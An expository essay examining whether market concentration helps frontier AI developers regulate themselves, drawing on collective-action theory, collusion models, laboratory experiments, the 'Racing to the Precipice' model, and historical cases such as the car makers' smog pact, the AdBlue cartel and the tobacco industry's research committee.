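# Market concentration among frontier AI developers as a condition for self-regulation

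## Self-regulation, concentration and how each is measured

Under industry self-regulation, firms set and enforce their own rules of conduct without a legal duty to do so. American film studios and video-game publishers, for example, rate their own products. Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms account for most of an industry's activity. Writers on regulation often claim that an industry regulates itself best when a few large firms dominate it.

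That claim now bears on a proposal about artificial intelligence. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to coordinate the pace of its progress, and Sam Altman, the head of its rival OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needs pacing. Only a few companies build frontier AI systems, so if having few firms does make restraint easier, AI should be a favourable case. But "few firms" can mean several different things, and there is less evidence for the general claim than its popularity suggests.

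### What counts as self-regulation

Scholars disagree about what counts as self-regulation. Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie (2021), in *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?*, note that some apply the word to any rule from a non-governmental body, while others reserve it for rules that the regulated party both writes and enforces. They define it broadly, as a firm or an association of firms issuing commands to itself, even if the motive is fear of what a government would otherwise do. Such cases would be hard to exclude, since the OECD's survey *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015) reports that firms have frequently started schemes because they saw regulation coming.

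On that broad definition, a single company's internal policy is also self-regulation. It should be considered separately in questions about concentration, because one firm can adopt or drop a policy without anyone else's consent. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, gives the example of Anthropic, which abandoned a safety guarantee for new model releases and explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". An industry-wide rule is meant to address that complaint, since competitors sign it too. The Frontier Model Forum, an existing association of AI developers, could adopt such a rule. According to Thomas, every major developer except Elon Musk's xAI belongs to the forum, but it has no legal power and membership is voluntary.

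Government regulation is at the other end, where the state writes the rules and punishes violations. Many arrangements fall between the two. The OECD uses the term co-regulation for schemes that an industry runs together with a public authority. It describes a range of roles for the state, from handing its own legal duties to an industry body to silently influencing a scheme that is not backed by law.

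American stockbroking has a strong form of supervised self-regulation. Every brokerage firm must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules of conduct, examines its members and can fine them or bar them from the trade. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves the rules, and a firm can appeal a penalty to the agency and then to a federal court. Thomas wants Congress to give the Frontier Model Forum the same role for AI, and an article in City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, suggests a similar body for digital technology. These plans are not self-regulation in the strict sense. The law compels firms to join FINRA, so its record is poor evidence on whether rivals can keep an agreement that any of them may leave.

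The September 2026 proposal is also an unusual form of self-regulation because it concerns collective restraint, in which several rival developers agree to slow, delay or limit something that each would do if it acted alone. Most schemes in the literature are milder. The OECD's 23 case studies largely cover advertising codes, complaint services, toy-safety marks, age ratings and similar schemes. A toymaker can still sell toys that it submits to a safety test, whereas a developer that holds back its strongest model may lose the market to a rival, so lessons from the toymaker's case may not apply.

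### How strongly the literature makes the claim

In an early academic work, *Industry Self-Regulation*, Lad and Gupta (1983) drew on economics, organisation theory and political analysis to develop propositions about when self-regulation arises, how it operates and its results. They left the testing to future research.

In *The Limits of Business Self-Regulation*, Maitland (1985) wrote that self-regulation "has never lived up to its promise". He traced the failure to its benefits, which are typically public goods that a firm enjoys whether or not it contributed to them. If an industry improves its reputation, for example, a firm that did nothing benefits as a free rider. Maitland also blamed the "extreme fragmentation of business in the U.S." and the barriers that the country had put in the way of joint action by firms. This suggests that concentrated industries regulate themselves better,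 but his remedy is as much about organisation as about the number of firms. He contrasts the U.S. with societies where a peak organisation, an umbrella body for business, administers collective action, and an industry of many firms can have such a body.

Gunningham and Rees (1997) took a slightly more favourable view in *Industry self-regulation*, arguing that self-regulation can be effective and efficient "at least in some contexts" and that economists and regulatory theorists had dismissed it too early. They examined it from five angles, none of which was the number of firms: mediating institutions, industrial morality, how firms institutionalise responsibility, responses to outside pressure, and the roles of the state and third parties.

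The OECD states the claim most plainly. It says that a small number of players with wide coverage of the industry "can facilitate" a scheme, because they may find it easier to reach consensus, comply with common rules, enforce them and spot cheats. It adds that a small number of players may also raise the risk of anticompetitive behaviour. Governments, businesses and civil society groups supplied the survey's case studies, mostly without independent evaluation. The survey also leaves out schemes that largely failed, so it cannot show whether schemes survive more often in concentrated industries.

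In the Australian Treasury's *Industry environ. and market circumstances*, a government taskforce reported opposing views on whether market concentration helps self-regulation. The Australian Consumers' Association told it that self-regulation works well with a few large players, such as banks or insurers, rather than many small ones, such as financial planners. The taskforce's own consultant took nearly the opposite view, arguing that when relatively many firms compete with similar products, they save money by running a scheme together and have a reason to care about each other's conduct, because one firm's misconduct is likely to hurt the others' sales. The consultant added that where economies of scale leave very few firms dominant, those firms are more likely to use self-regulation to reduce competition among themselves. The taskforce concluded that self-regulation works better in competitive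 markets, but less well among a broad spread of small businesses that do not communicate with each other.

The two views are compatible, because having few firms makes agreement easier, whether that agreement serves the public or harms it.

*Self-Regulation of Pollution* presents the strongest version of the claim, using a mathematical model. In the model, a firm cleans up voluntarily because customers will then pay more for its product, but it can charge the higher price only if it has some power over prices. Voluntary action therefore becomes less efficient as an industry becomes more competitive, and it works best in highly concentrated industries, for pollutants that accumulate. This result depends on buyers rewarding the effort. Buyers of AI services might well pay more for a safer product, but they seem less likely to pay more because its developer had postponed a stronger one.

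Evidence from real industries gives the claim more limited support. *Fragmented or cohesive transnational private regulation of sustainability standards* (2018) compares forestry, clothing, IT-electronics and chemicals to explain why some industries end up with several competing private regulators and others with one. Its strongest explanation for fragmentation combines low concentration, civil society involvement in governance, and a first regulator with stringent standards. This finding concerns how many regulators an industry has rather than whether firms obey them.

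Rival explanations emphasize other conditions. The Regulatory Review's *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance* holds that private rules seem to work only when customers are big and suppliers have high fixed costs and thin margins. The big customers enforce the rules by demanding that suppliers comply, which requires a critical mass of them but not all. Size matters in this account too, but for buyers rather than suppliers. Cusumano and colleagues, who studied films, video games, broadcast advertising and airline reservation systems, emphasize a credible threat of government regulation, though they describe their sample as small and exploratory.

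Frontier AI also fits badly with a condition about the risk of harm, which is separate from the number of firms. The Australian Treasury chapter concludes that self-regulation is likely to be most effective where there is no high risk of serious or widespread harm, but the case for slowing AI down rests on the belief that there is such a risk. The OECD is less categorical, saying that compliance may need to be very high for a scheme to count as a success where health and safety are at serious risk. On either view, an agreement that covers most of the industry may not be enough, and this affects which measure of concentration is worth looking at.

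### Two measures of concentration

The concentration ratio adds up the market shares of the largest firms, often the top four. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) squares the percentage share of every firm in the market and adds the squares, which gives large firms extra weight. It runs from near 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, the squares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, and the HHI is 3,000. If ten firms hold equal shares, each contributes 100, and the HHI is 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, which is about 3.3 for the first market and ten for the second.

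| Market shares | Number of firms | Four-firm ratio | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent | 4 | 100% | 3,000 |
| Four firms with 25 percent each | 4 | 100% | 2,500 |
| One firm with 50 percent, fifty with 1 percent each | 51 | 53% | 2,550 |
| Ten firms with 10 percent each | 10 | 40% | 1,000 |

The two middle rows have almost the same HHI, even though an agreement among all the firms needs four signatures in one market and fifty-one in the other. The concentration ratio differs between these two markets, but it can be the same for four equal firms as for one dominant firm and three small ones.

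Both measures also require choosing what the shares measure. Economists usually use sales. For collective restraint, the relevant measure is a firm's ability to do what the others have agreed not to do. Suppose a developer earns 1 percent of the industry's revenue and has a model as capable as the leader's. It adds only one point to the HHI, but it could wreck the agreement by itself. That would make it a hold-out, a firm whose refusal to join weakens or defeats an agreement among the others.

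For AI, the relevant count is the number of developers at the frontier, which has no sharp boundary. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The paper acknowledges that this definition is too imprecise for use in regulation and suggests training compute as a first marker. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is a rough marker because better data and algorithms can produce the same performance with less computation.

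### Few firms, unequal firms, protected firms

"Concentrated" runs together three properties that can occur separately, and an agreement depends on each of them in its own way.

One measure of concentration is the number of firms. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, and Thomas expects an AI counterpart to have perhaps a dozen. He thinks this would make oversight far more focused, because a frontier developer could not hide among thousands of others, as a fraudulent broker can. He also thinks such a small group would hold a great deal of power and would need independent directors and protection for whistleblowers.

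Inequality in size between firms is a separate factor. In the market with one very large firm and fifty small ones, the large firm may have so much at stake that it pays for a scheme almost alone. It may also run the scheme for its own benefit, a danger the OECD calls favouritism. A market of four equal firms has no dominant firm to lead a scheme or abuse it.

Protection, which economists call barriers to entry, is whatever keeps newcomers out, such as a very large initial investment, a patent or a licence. Neither the concentration ratio nor the HHI measures it, because both describe the market on one day. Suppose the four equal firms in a market sign an agreement when the HHI is 2,500. If six newcomers enter and all ten firms end up the same size, the HHI falls to 1,000 and the agreement covers only 40 percent of the market, even though all four signatories have kept to it.

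Barriers to entry can substitute for a small number of firms. Stockbroking has many firms, but nobody can enter the business without joining FINRA, so newcomers are bound by the rules too. However, a barrier that would make an agreement last is also a reason to suspect it. The Australian taskforce's consultant was worried about a market where economies of scale kept the number of firms very small.

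It is unclear how well protected the frontier AI developers are from new competitors. Thomas points out that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in compute, but two practices lower this barrier to entry. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so a newcomer can start from a finished model. Others use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model to gain some of its abilities without repeating all of the work behind them. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues listed rapid proliferation among the main difficulties of regulating frontier AI. If followers can reach the frontier by these routes, the number of leading developers today shows how many firms must sign an agreement now, but is a poor guide to how many must sign a year later.

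## Why a small number of firms can restrain itself more easily

The case that a small number of firms can restrain itself more easily rests on arguments economists developed for ordinary markets. A firm with a large share of a common benefit may pay for it alone. Firms that deal with each other year after year can punish one that cheats. A small group also finds it easier to reach an agreement and to notice when someone breaks it. Each argument has a known weakness, and several of these weaknesses apply to AI development.

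### The large firm that acts alone

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) examined when members of a group will pay for something that benefits all of them. Suppose an action costs C and brings the group a total benefit of V, and one firm receives a share s of that benefit. The firm will act alone if sV is greater than C, which means s must be greater than C/V. With a benefit of 100 and a cost of 30, the threshold is 30 percent. A firm that receives 40 percent of the benefit pays 30 to gain 40, so it acts even if no rival helps. If ten firms receive 10 percent each, any firm acting alone loses 20, so none acts, even though the group would gain a net 70.

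Olson concluded that self-interested people will not act in their common interest "unless the number of individuals in a group is quite small" or coercion or a special incentive makes them do so. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who quotes the passage, notes that others came to call this claim the zero contribution thesis.

Whether any firm will act depends on the largest firm's share, and the number of firms matters only because it affects that share. With the same benefit and cost, four equal firms with 25 percent each will do nothing, while a firm with 50 percent will act even if it has fifty tiny rivals.

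A firm's gain from preventing an accident also need not shrink as the number of firms grows. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that an AI counterpart to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. A developer that prevents such an accident protects its own business, however many rivals it also protects. As rivals are added, the total benefit grows and the developer's share of it falls, but its own gain stays the same unless the new rivals take its customers.

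*Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) challenges Olson more directly. It models groups that lobby against each other for a prize. If each member's cost rises at least as fast as the square of their effort, larger groups are more effective even when members must divide the prize among themselves. A large group can spread the work across more people, which greatly reduces the total cost when costs rise this steeply. If costs rise less steeply, larger groups are still more effective when enough of the prize is a public good.

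The bigger difficulty for AI is that Olson's condition applies to goods that one firm can provide for everyone. Published safety research is one such good, and a large developer may find it worth funding even if others copy it. But a large developer cannot slow down on the others' behalf, so it needs their agreement. If one of five developers pauses and the other four carry on, the pause may achieve very little, because the danger depends mostly on the least restrained developer.

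### Repeated dealing

Each member of an agreement may be tempted to break it, and *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) sets out the standard argument for why agreements are easier to sustain with few firms. Suppose n equal firms earn a total profit of π in each period while they keep an agreement, so that each earns π/n. A firm that cheats takes the whole π for one period. The agreement then collapses, and competition leaves every firm with no profit from then on.

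Whether cheating pays depends on how much a firm values the future. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. It is close to 1 for a patient firm, and it is lower if the firm is impatient or doubts that there will be a next period. Keeping the agreement is worth π/n + δπ/n + δ²π/n and so on, which adds up to π/(n(1 − δ)). Cheating is worth π. The firm keeps the agreement if

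π/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ π, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

In the standard model of repeated price competition, two firms can sustain an agreement to keep prices high only if each has a discount factor of at least 0.5, meaning it values next period's profit at least half as much as this period's. The minimum rises to 0.67 for three firms and 0.9 for ten. A firm that cheats takes the same profit however many firms there are, but in a larger group it has a smaller share of the agreement's profits to lose.

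This calculation assumes that the other firms notice cheating after one period. If they take k periods, a cheating firm earns π + δπ + … + δ^(k−1)π, which equals π(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as profitable as cheating when δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n. The table gives the lowest discount factor at which an agreement can hold.

| Number of firms | Cheating noticed after 1 period | After 2 periods | After 4 periods |
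|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Slow detection can cancel the advantage of having few firms. Two firms that take seven periods to notice cheating need a discount factor of 0.91, which is slightly higher than what ten firms need if they notice it after one period.

Firms that meet the condition can sustain an agreement, but they may still never cooperate. The threat to end cooperation if someone cheats may also not be credible, because a collapse hurts the cheated firms as well as the cheat. They might prefer to forgive and start again, and a firm that expects forgiveness has less reason not to cheat. Fonseca and Normann report that earlier experiments found little sign of this problem. They also mention some models of price competition between capacity-limited firms in which the required discount factor falls as the number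 of firms rises, the reverse of the usual result.

The assumption of equal firms matters more here. If a firm with a share s of the profit could take the whole market by cheating, the same algebra gives δ ≥ 1 − s, so the smallest firm is the hardest to keep in the agreement. In a market divided 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the smallest firm needs a discount factor of at least 0.9, the same as each firm in a market of ten equal firms, even though the HHI is 3,000. A small steelmaker could not take the whole market because it lacks the mills. A small AI developer with a model as good as the leader's might come closer, if it could rent enough computing power to serve the customers.

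### Noticing a cheat

In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) assumed that the few sellers in a market would like to collude, and argued that the difficulty of policing an agreement prevents them. A member earns more by secretly breaking the agreement than by keeping it, so the agreement's strength depends on how well the members can detect a breach. Carlton and Peltzman (2010) call this theory a central pillar of merger policy in most of the world's antitrust regimes.

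The sellers in Stigler's model cannot see each other's prices, only where customers go. A firm that loses unusually many customers to one rival will suspect a secret discount. But customers also switch for ordinary reasons, so a firm that cheats by discounting secretly can take some extra business without being noticed. Stigler calculated that the amount it can safely take from each rival hardly depends on the number of rivals, so its total gain grows roughly in proportion to that number. In an example with ten sellers and 100 buyers, nine in ten of whom would normally stay with their supplier, the cheat can add 5.4 percent to its sales by taking customers from one rival and about 50 percent by taking them from all nine. If the nine pool their information, the 50 percent falls to about 29 percent. Pooling works less well in a large group, because it costs more and the cheat may be one of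 the members supplying the information.

Stigler's model also gives a reason, besides convenience, to use the HHI. Chance variation in which seller wins new customers makes cheating harder to detect, and in the model this variation shrinks as the HHI rises.

Stigler's own evidence was thin, as he acknowledged. After adjusting for circulation, evening newspapers in 53 cities charged about 5 percent more than average for advertising if they had no evening rival, and about 5 percent less if they had one. Doubling the number of radio stations in a county was associated with advertising rates only about 5 percent lower. Across 17 industries, he saw no link between concentration and profits until the HHI reached about 2,500 or the four largest firms held about 80 percent of output. In his model, the number of rivals matters no more than the number of buyers, the number of new buyers and the inequality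 in size among sellers.

How easily firms can police an agreement also depends on its subject. Stigler gave "directions of research" as an example of a poor subject for collusion, because rivals have no clear best policy to settle on. An agreement to slow AI development has this weakness, since developers would first need to define what counts as too fast. A breach might also stay hidden for a long time, because a secret training run takes no customers from rivals until the new model is on sale, whereas a secret discount must win customers to be worth offering. This means that k in the repeated-game condition could be large.

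Large projects are hard to hide. Stigler pointed out that a seller that secretly cuts its price for 100 customers has a 63 percent chance of being found out if each customer has a 1 percent chance of revealing the cut. In general, the chance of discovery is 1 − (1 − p)^m, where p is each person's chance of leaking and m is the number of people who know. The same formula applies to employees who know about a forbidden training run, provided that they leak independently.

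### Reaching an agreement

Firms have to negotiate an agreement before they can police it. A group of n firms contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair may have its own dispute. Two firms form one pair, four form six, and the dozen or so members that Thomas expects in an AI regulatory body would form about 66.

Counting the relationships between individual firms exaggerates the difficulty of reaching agreement when they negotiate through an association. If twelve members each deal with one secretariat, there are twelve relationships to manage. AI developers already have such an association, the Frontier Model Forum. The count also ignores how much the firms' interests differ. Two developers with opposed commercial plans may fail to agree on terms that ten similar developers would accept.

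### Laboratory markets

These arguments are hard to test on real industries. Fonseca and Normann point out that researchers see only the cartels that firms chose to form and that authorities then caught and prosecuted. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter sets the number of firms. Nearly all of the relevant experiments study collusion on prices or output, which uses the same mechanism for a harmful purpose.

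Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, compared experimental markets of two to five firms in which participants chose how much to produce. Firms collude in such a market by holding output down. Output was closer to the collusive level in markets with two firms than in markets with four, and more of the two-firm markets qualified as collusive. Fonseca and Normann infer that more than three firms are unlikely to collude without talking. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists later studies with similar results, although one comparison of two and three firms found no significant difference when the participants were managers.

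Fonseca and Normann added conversation between firms. They recruited 168 students at the University of Exeter, each of whom played one firm in a market of two, four, six or eight. Each market had 300 simulated customers who would pay up to 100 for one unit. In every round, each participant chose a whole-number price between 0 and 100. The firm with the lowest price sold to all the customers and had no production costs, and firms that tied for the lowest price split the profit. Everyone then saw all the prices. The main treatments had six markets of each size. Participants in them played 29 rounds without any contact, then 24 rounds in which they could exchange typed messages for a minute before setting prices.

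| Firms | Average selling price without talking | Average selling price with talking | Average length of an agreement at 100 | Chance of returning to 100 in the next round after a price below 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 10.8 rounds | 19% |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 16.0 rounds | 9% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 4.3 rounds | 4% |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 3.6 rounds | 1% |

The last two columns cover the rounds with talking. Without talking, only pairs kept the price well above cost. Talking raised the price in all 24 markets, and groups of eight that talked did slightly better than pairs that could not. Talking helped groups of four the most, because pairs already did fairly well without it. But individual groups differed widely, and among the markets with talking, only the difference between two and eight firms was statistically significant.

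These results are a problem for a theory that relies only on the number of firms. Promises in the experiment were unenforceable, so on the standard analysis talking should not have changed anyone's incentive to cheat. After the twentieth round of each phase, the chance of another round was 5/6, or 0.83. If that is used as the discount factor, it is below the 0.875 that eight firms need, yet groups of eight that talked kept the average price above half the maximum. Talking also had a lasting effect. In a separate treatment, groups of four talked first and then could not, and their average price in the silent phase was 67.0, compared with 6.0 for groups that had not talked before.

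The last column shows that groups of eight almost never restored full collusion in the round after a price drop, even though they could discuss what had gone wrong. A large group of AI developers might likewise reach an agreement but be unable to repair it after the first breach.

The kind of communication also matters. Freitag, Roux and Thoni (2020), in *Communication and Market Sharing*, found that prices rose only slightly when firms had hard information, which others can verify, but substantially when they had soft information, which others must take on trust. Publishing compliance data may therefore do less than regular conversation to hold a group together.

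Studies of real cartels show no simple relationship between concentration and collusion, but this does not refute the experiments. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) ran new experimental markets with two, four and six firms. They argued in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* that very small groups may not bother to form a cartel because they already earn high profits without one.

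Cooperation was much easier in these markets than it is in AI development. Participants could see any cheating immediately, and they kept the whole gain from cooperating. Developers that slow down would give up revenue, while much of the benefit would go to the public.

### How the number of teams affects a race

Even if developers cannot reach an agreement, their number affects how dangerous their competition becomes. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this effect in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report that was published as an article in *AI & Society* in 2016.

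In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, teams do not mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. When μ is large, capability decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

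Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1. If μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so each has less to lose by being careless.

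If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks because strong teams have less need to. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(e(n − 1) + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. With more teams, each chooses a lower safety level at any given capability, but a strong team is also more likely to win. When μ is large, the second effect outweighs the first, so adding teams reduces the danger.

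If all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the leader and the runner-up. The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking. More teams increase the danger because they shrink the average gap.

The table applies the model's formulas to an enmity of 0.5 and gives the chance of disaster.

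| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 6 | 5 teams, μ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

Nobody has measured μ (the importance of skill relative to risk-taking) or e (the enmity between teams) for real developers, so the model's general pattern is more informative than its percentages. Fewer teams usually means less danger, but there are exceptions when skill matters much more than risk-taking. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge is the most useful way to reduce their number, and that lower enmity always helps.

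The table also shows a conflict with Stigler's argument. An agreement needs monitoring, but rivals can learn from it how close they are to each other. With two teams and μ at 6, moving from private to public knowledge raises the chance of disaster from about 2 to 8 percent. If an agreement with full disclosure broke down, the race that followed might be worse than the one before it. An inspector that reported only breaches would reduce this risk.

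### One mistake is enough

Having more developers can increase the risk of harm even if all of them are careful and none wants to race. Suppose each must decide whether to release a system that would in fact do serious harm, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. One release is enough to cause the harm, and the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 5 percent for one developer, 14 percent for three and 40 percent for ten. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which any member of a group can act for everyone, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic member. Trout counts it among the problems of the frontier AI industry.

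The figures hold only if the developers' mistakes are independent. Developers that rely on the same tests and published research will tend to make the same mistakes, and if their mistakes coincided completely, ten developers would be no more dangerous than one. Reducing the number of developers also does not improve the judgement of those that remain.

Changing the decision rule would help more than reducing the number of developers. If three developers had to consent to each release, a harmful release would go ahead only if all three misjudged it. The chance of that would be about one in 8,000, assuming their errors were independent. But any one of them could also block a harmless release, perhaps for commercial reasons.

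### When one firm might win for good

The repeated-game argument works because a cheat has to face its rivals again. A developer that gained a permanent lead would not. To see how much this matters, suppose that a firm that cheats has a probability w of escaping punishment altogether and keeping the whole profit π in every later period. Cheating is then worth π + wδπ/(1 − δ), and the condition for keeping the agreement becomes

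δ(1 − w) ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Since δ is below 1, firms cannot sustain an agreement once w reaches 1/n, however patient they are. With two firms, that threshold is an even chance of winning for good by cheating, and with ten it is one chance in ten. Having fewer firms still helps, but the agreement also depends on what they believe about the prize. The calculation leaves out the danger of the technology, and a developer that expects a rushed victory to end in disaster has less reason to cheat.

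It is disputed whether AI development is this kind of race. *AI race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the model by Armstrong and colleagues applies where the first team to develop a technology gets a disproportionate share of its benefits. It also warns that public talk of a winner-take-all contest may make cooperation harder. If leads are temporary, each new generation of AI models is another round, and the threat of retaliation again restrains firms.

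The race model also shows that the size of the lead matters as well as the number of firms. When enmity is 1 and capabilities are public, a leader only 0.1 ahead of a single rival chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. With five teams and a leader 0.8 ahead, the chance is 20 percent. A clear leader can be careful without the agreement that two close rivals would need.

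Close rivals can keep an agreement more easily than unequal ones, as long as neither expects to win permanently. Under the condition δ ≥ 1 − s, two firms with equal shares need a discount factor of only 0.5, while in a market split 80 to 20, the smaller firm needs one of at least 0.8 to have no incentive to cheat. But if close rivals failed to agree, their race would be more dangerous than one between unequal developers.

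## Concentrated industries whose self-regulation failed

A small number of firms may easily make and keep an agreement but still agree on the wrong thing. American car makers, cigarette companies and audit firms, and British newspaper publishers, all belonged to industries with few large firms and set up joint arrangements to deal with a public problem. Those arrangements ended in lawsuits, a statutory regulator or a public inquiry. These cases are well known because self-regulation failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often it fails in concentrated industries. They do show that concentration is not enough to make self-regulation work, and each shows a different way the argument from small numbers can fail.

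### Car makers and cleaner exhausts

By the 1960s, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors built nearly all the cars made in the United States. Public pressure over smog in Los Angeles had led the industry to work together on exhaust fumes, and in July 1955 the companies signed an agreement to share patents and technical data on pollution-control devices. As the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California described it in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), the agreement also kept each company from announcing a device it had developed, or releasing information about it, unless the others agreed.

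The federal government had encouraged the four carmakers to cooperate, but in January 1969 the Justice Department sued them and their trade association, alleging that they had used that cooperation to hold back pollution control. TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that the suit also listed seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators. The suit's main example was a device that feeds unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine and cost the buyer $5 to $10. The companies fitted it to all cars from the 1963 models onwards, but the government claimed that they could have done so a year earlier and had agreed to wait. Fifteen states made similar charges in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970). They alleged that some manufacturers had been willing to go ahead sooner, and that the companies had agreed to restrict publicity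 about their research.

The companies denied all of it, and no court decided whether they had conspired. A grand jury investigated for 18 months without issuing an indictment, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). The case ended in October 1969 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces, in which the companies admitted nothing. The same court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) barred them from agreeing to delay devices but let them continue joint research, a distinction that also matters for safety agreements between AI developers. In 1973 the court refused to make the companies fit devices to older cars at their own expense, holding that antitrust law offers no remedy for smog. The plaintiffs had by then given up trying to prove any specific delay, so the pact's effect on the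 air is not well documented, although its terms are.

The Pop History Dig's *Smog Conspiracy* quotes S. Smith Griswold, a Los Angeles County pollution official, who complained in 1964 that the pact had guaranteed that "no manufacturer would break ranks". A small group of firms that deal with each other every year should be good at keeping such an agreement. But their common interest did not lie in reducing the harm. A pollution-control device made a car more expensive, while the whole city shared the cleaner air. In the model of voluntary clean-up described earlier, customers pay more for a cleaner product, but a driver had little reason to pay for an improvement too small to notice. A company that fitted a device early would also have shown regulators that its rivals could do the same, so they all had a reason to wait.

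The pact in effect gave each company a veto over the others' announcements. A similar veto among AI developers would make the release of a dangerous system less likely, but it would also hold back remedies, as the pact did. An agreement between AI developers would need to distinguish dangerous systems from remedies, and some products, such as a model that finds security flaws, could count as either.

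The evidence is better in a European case, because the companies admitted taking part. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust with a fluid called AdBlue, which drivers must refill. On 25 June 2009, Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen agreed to use small AdBlue tanks with a range of 10,000 kilometres (European Commission, 2021). According to *Commission fines car manufacturers* (2021), the collusion lasted from then until October 2014, and the companies indicated to each other that none would aim to clean exhaust better than the law required. The EU's competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, said they had the technology to do better (DW, *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities*, 2021).

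The Commission fined Volkswagen €502.3 million and BMW €372.8 million. Daimler had revealed the cartel, so it received immunity and avoided a fine of about €727 million. According to Reed Smith's *EC imposes €875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021), a law firm's summary, this was the first time the Commission had found that collusion on technical development amounted to a cartel, so it cut all the fines by 20 percent. The Commission dropped a similar charge about petrol cars for lack of evidence.

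These three companies were only part of the European industry, but they met the conditions Stigler thought collusion needs. The size of a tank is easy to agree on, and a rival can check it by buying the car. AI developers could also turn a common set of safety tests from a minimum into a maximum. If they agreed on the tests, each would know that its rivals planned to do no more and would lose nothing by stopping there too.

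### The tobacco companies' research committee

*Blowing Smoke*, from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, counts six major cigarette manufacturers in the United States in 1954. Together they sold nearly all the country's cigarettes. After new research linked smoking with lung cancer, the heads of the biggest companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at a New York hotel to plan their response, according to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*.

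The advertisement "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" ran in more than 400 newspapers on 4 January 1954. According to *TIRC Announced*, 14 tobacco companies and trade associations sponsored it to reach 43 million Americans. The sponsors questioned the evidence against smoking and said their products were safe. They promised to fund research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" and to set up a Tobacco Industry Research Committee to manage it. A scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" would direct the research, with advice from scientists who had no stake in the industry.

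In practice Hill & Knowlton ran the committee, which had offices one floor below the firm's in the Empire State Building. In the US government's later case against Philip Morris, Judge Gladys Kessler called the committee "a sophisticated public relations vehicle" for denying the harms of smoking and reassuring the public. *Failed promises of the cigarette industry and its effect on consumer misperceptions* (Cummings, Morley and Hyland, 2002) compared the companies' 1954 pledges with what they said afterwards, alone and through their joint bodies, and judged that they had not kept their promises.

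Olson's theory, which predicts that a small group can supply a common good without coercion, explains this case well. Doubt about the link between smoking and cancer was such a good for cigarette makers because it protected every brand, and the largest companies gained the most from paying for it. A company with a less harmful cigarette would have been best placed to break with the others, but it could hardly have advertised it as less harmful without casting suspicion on its other brands.

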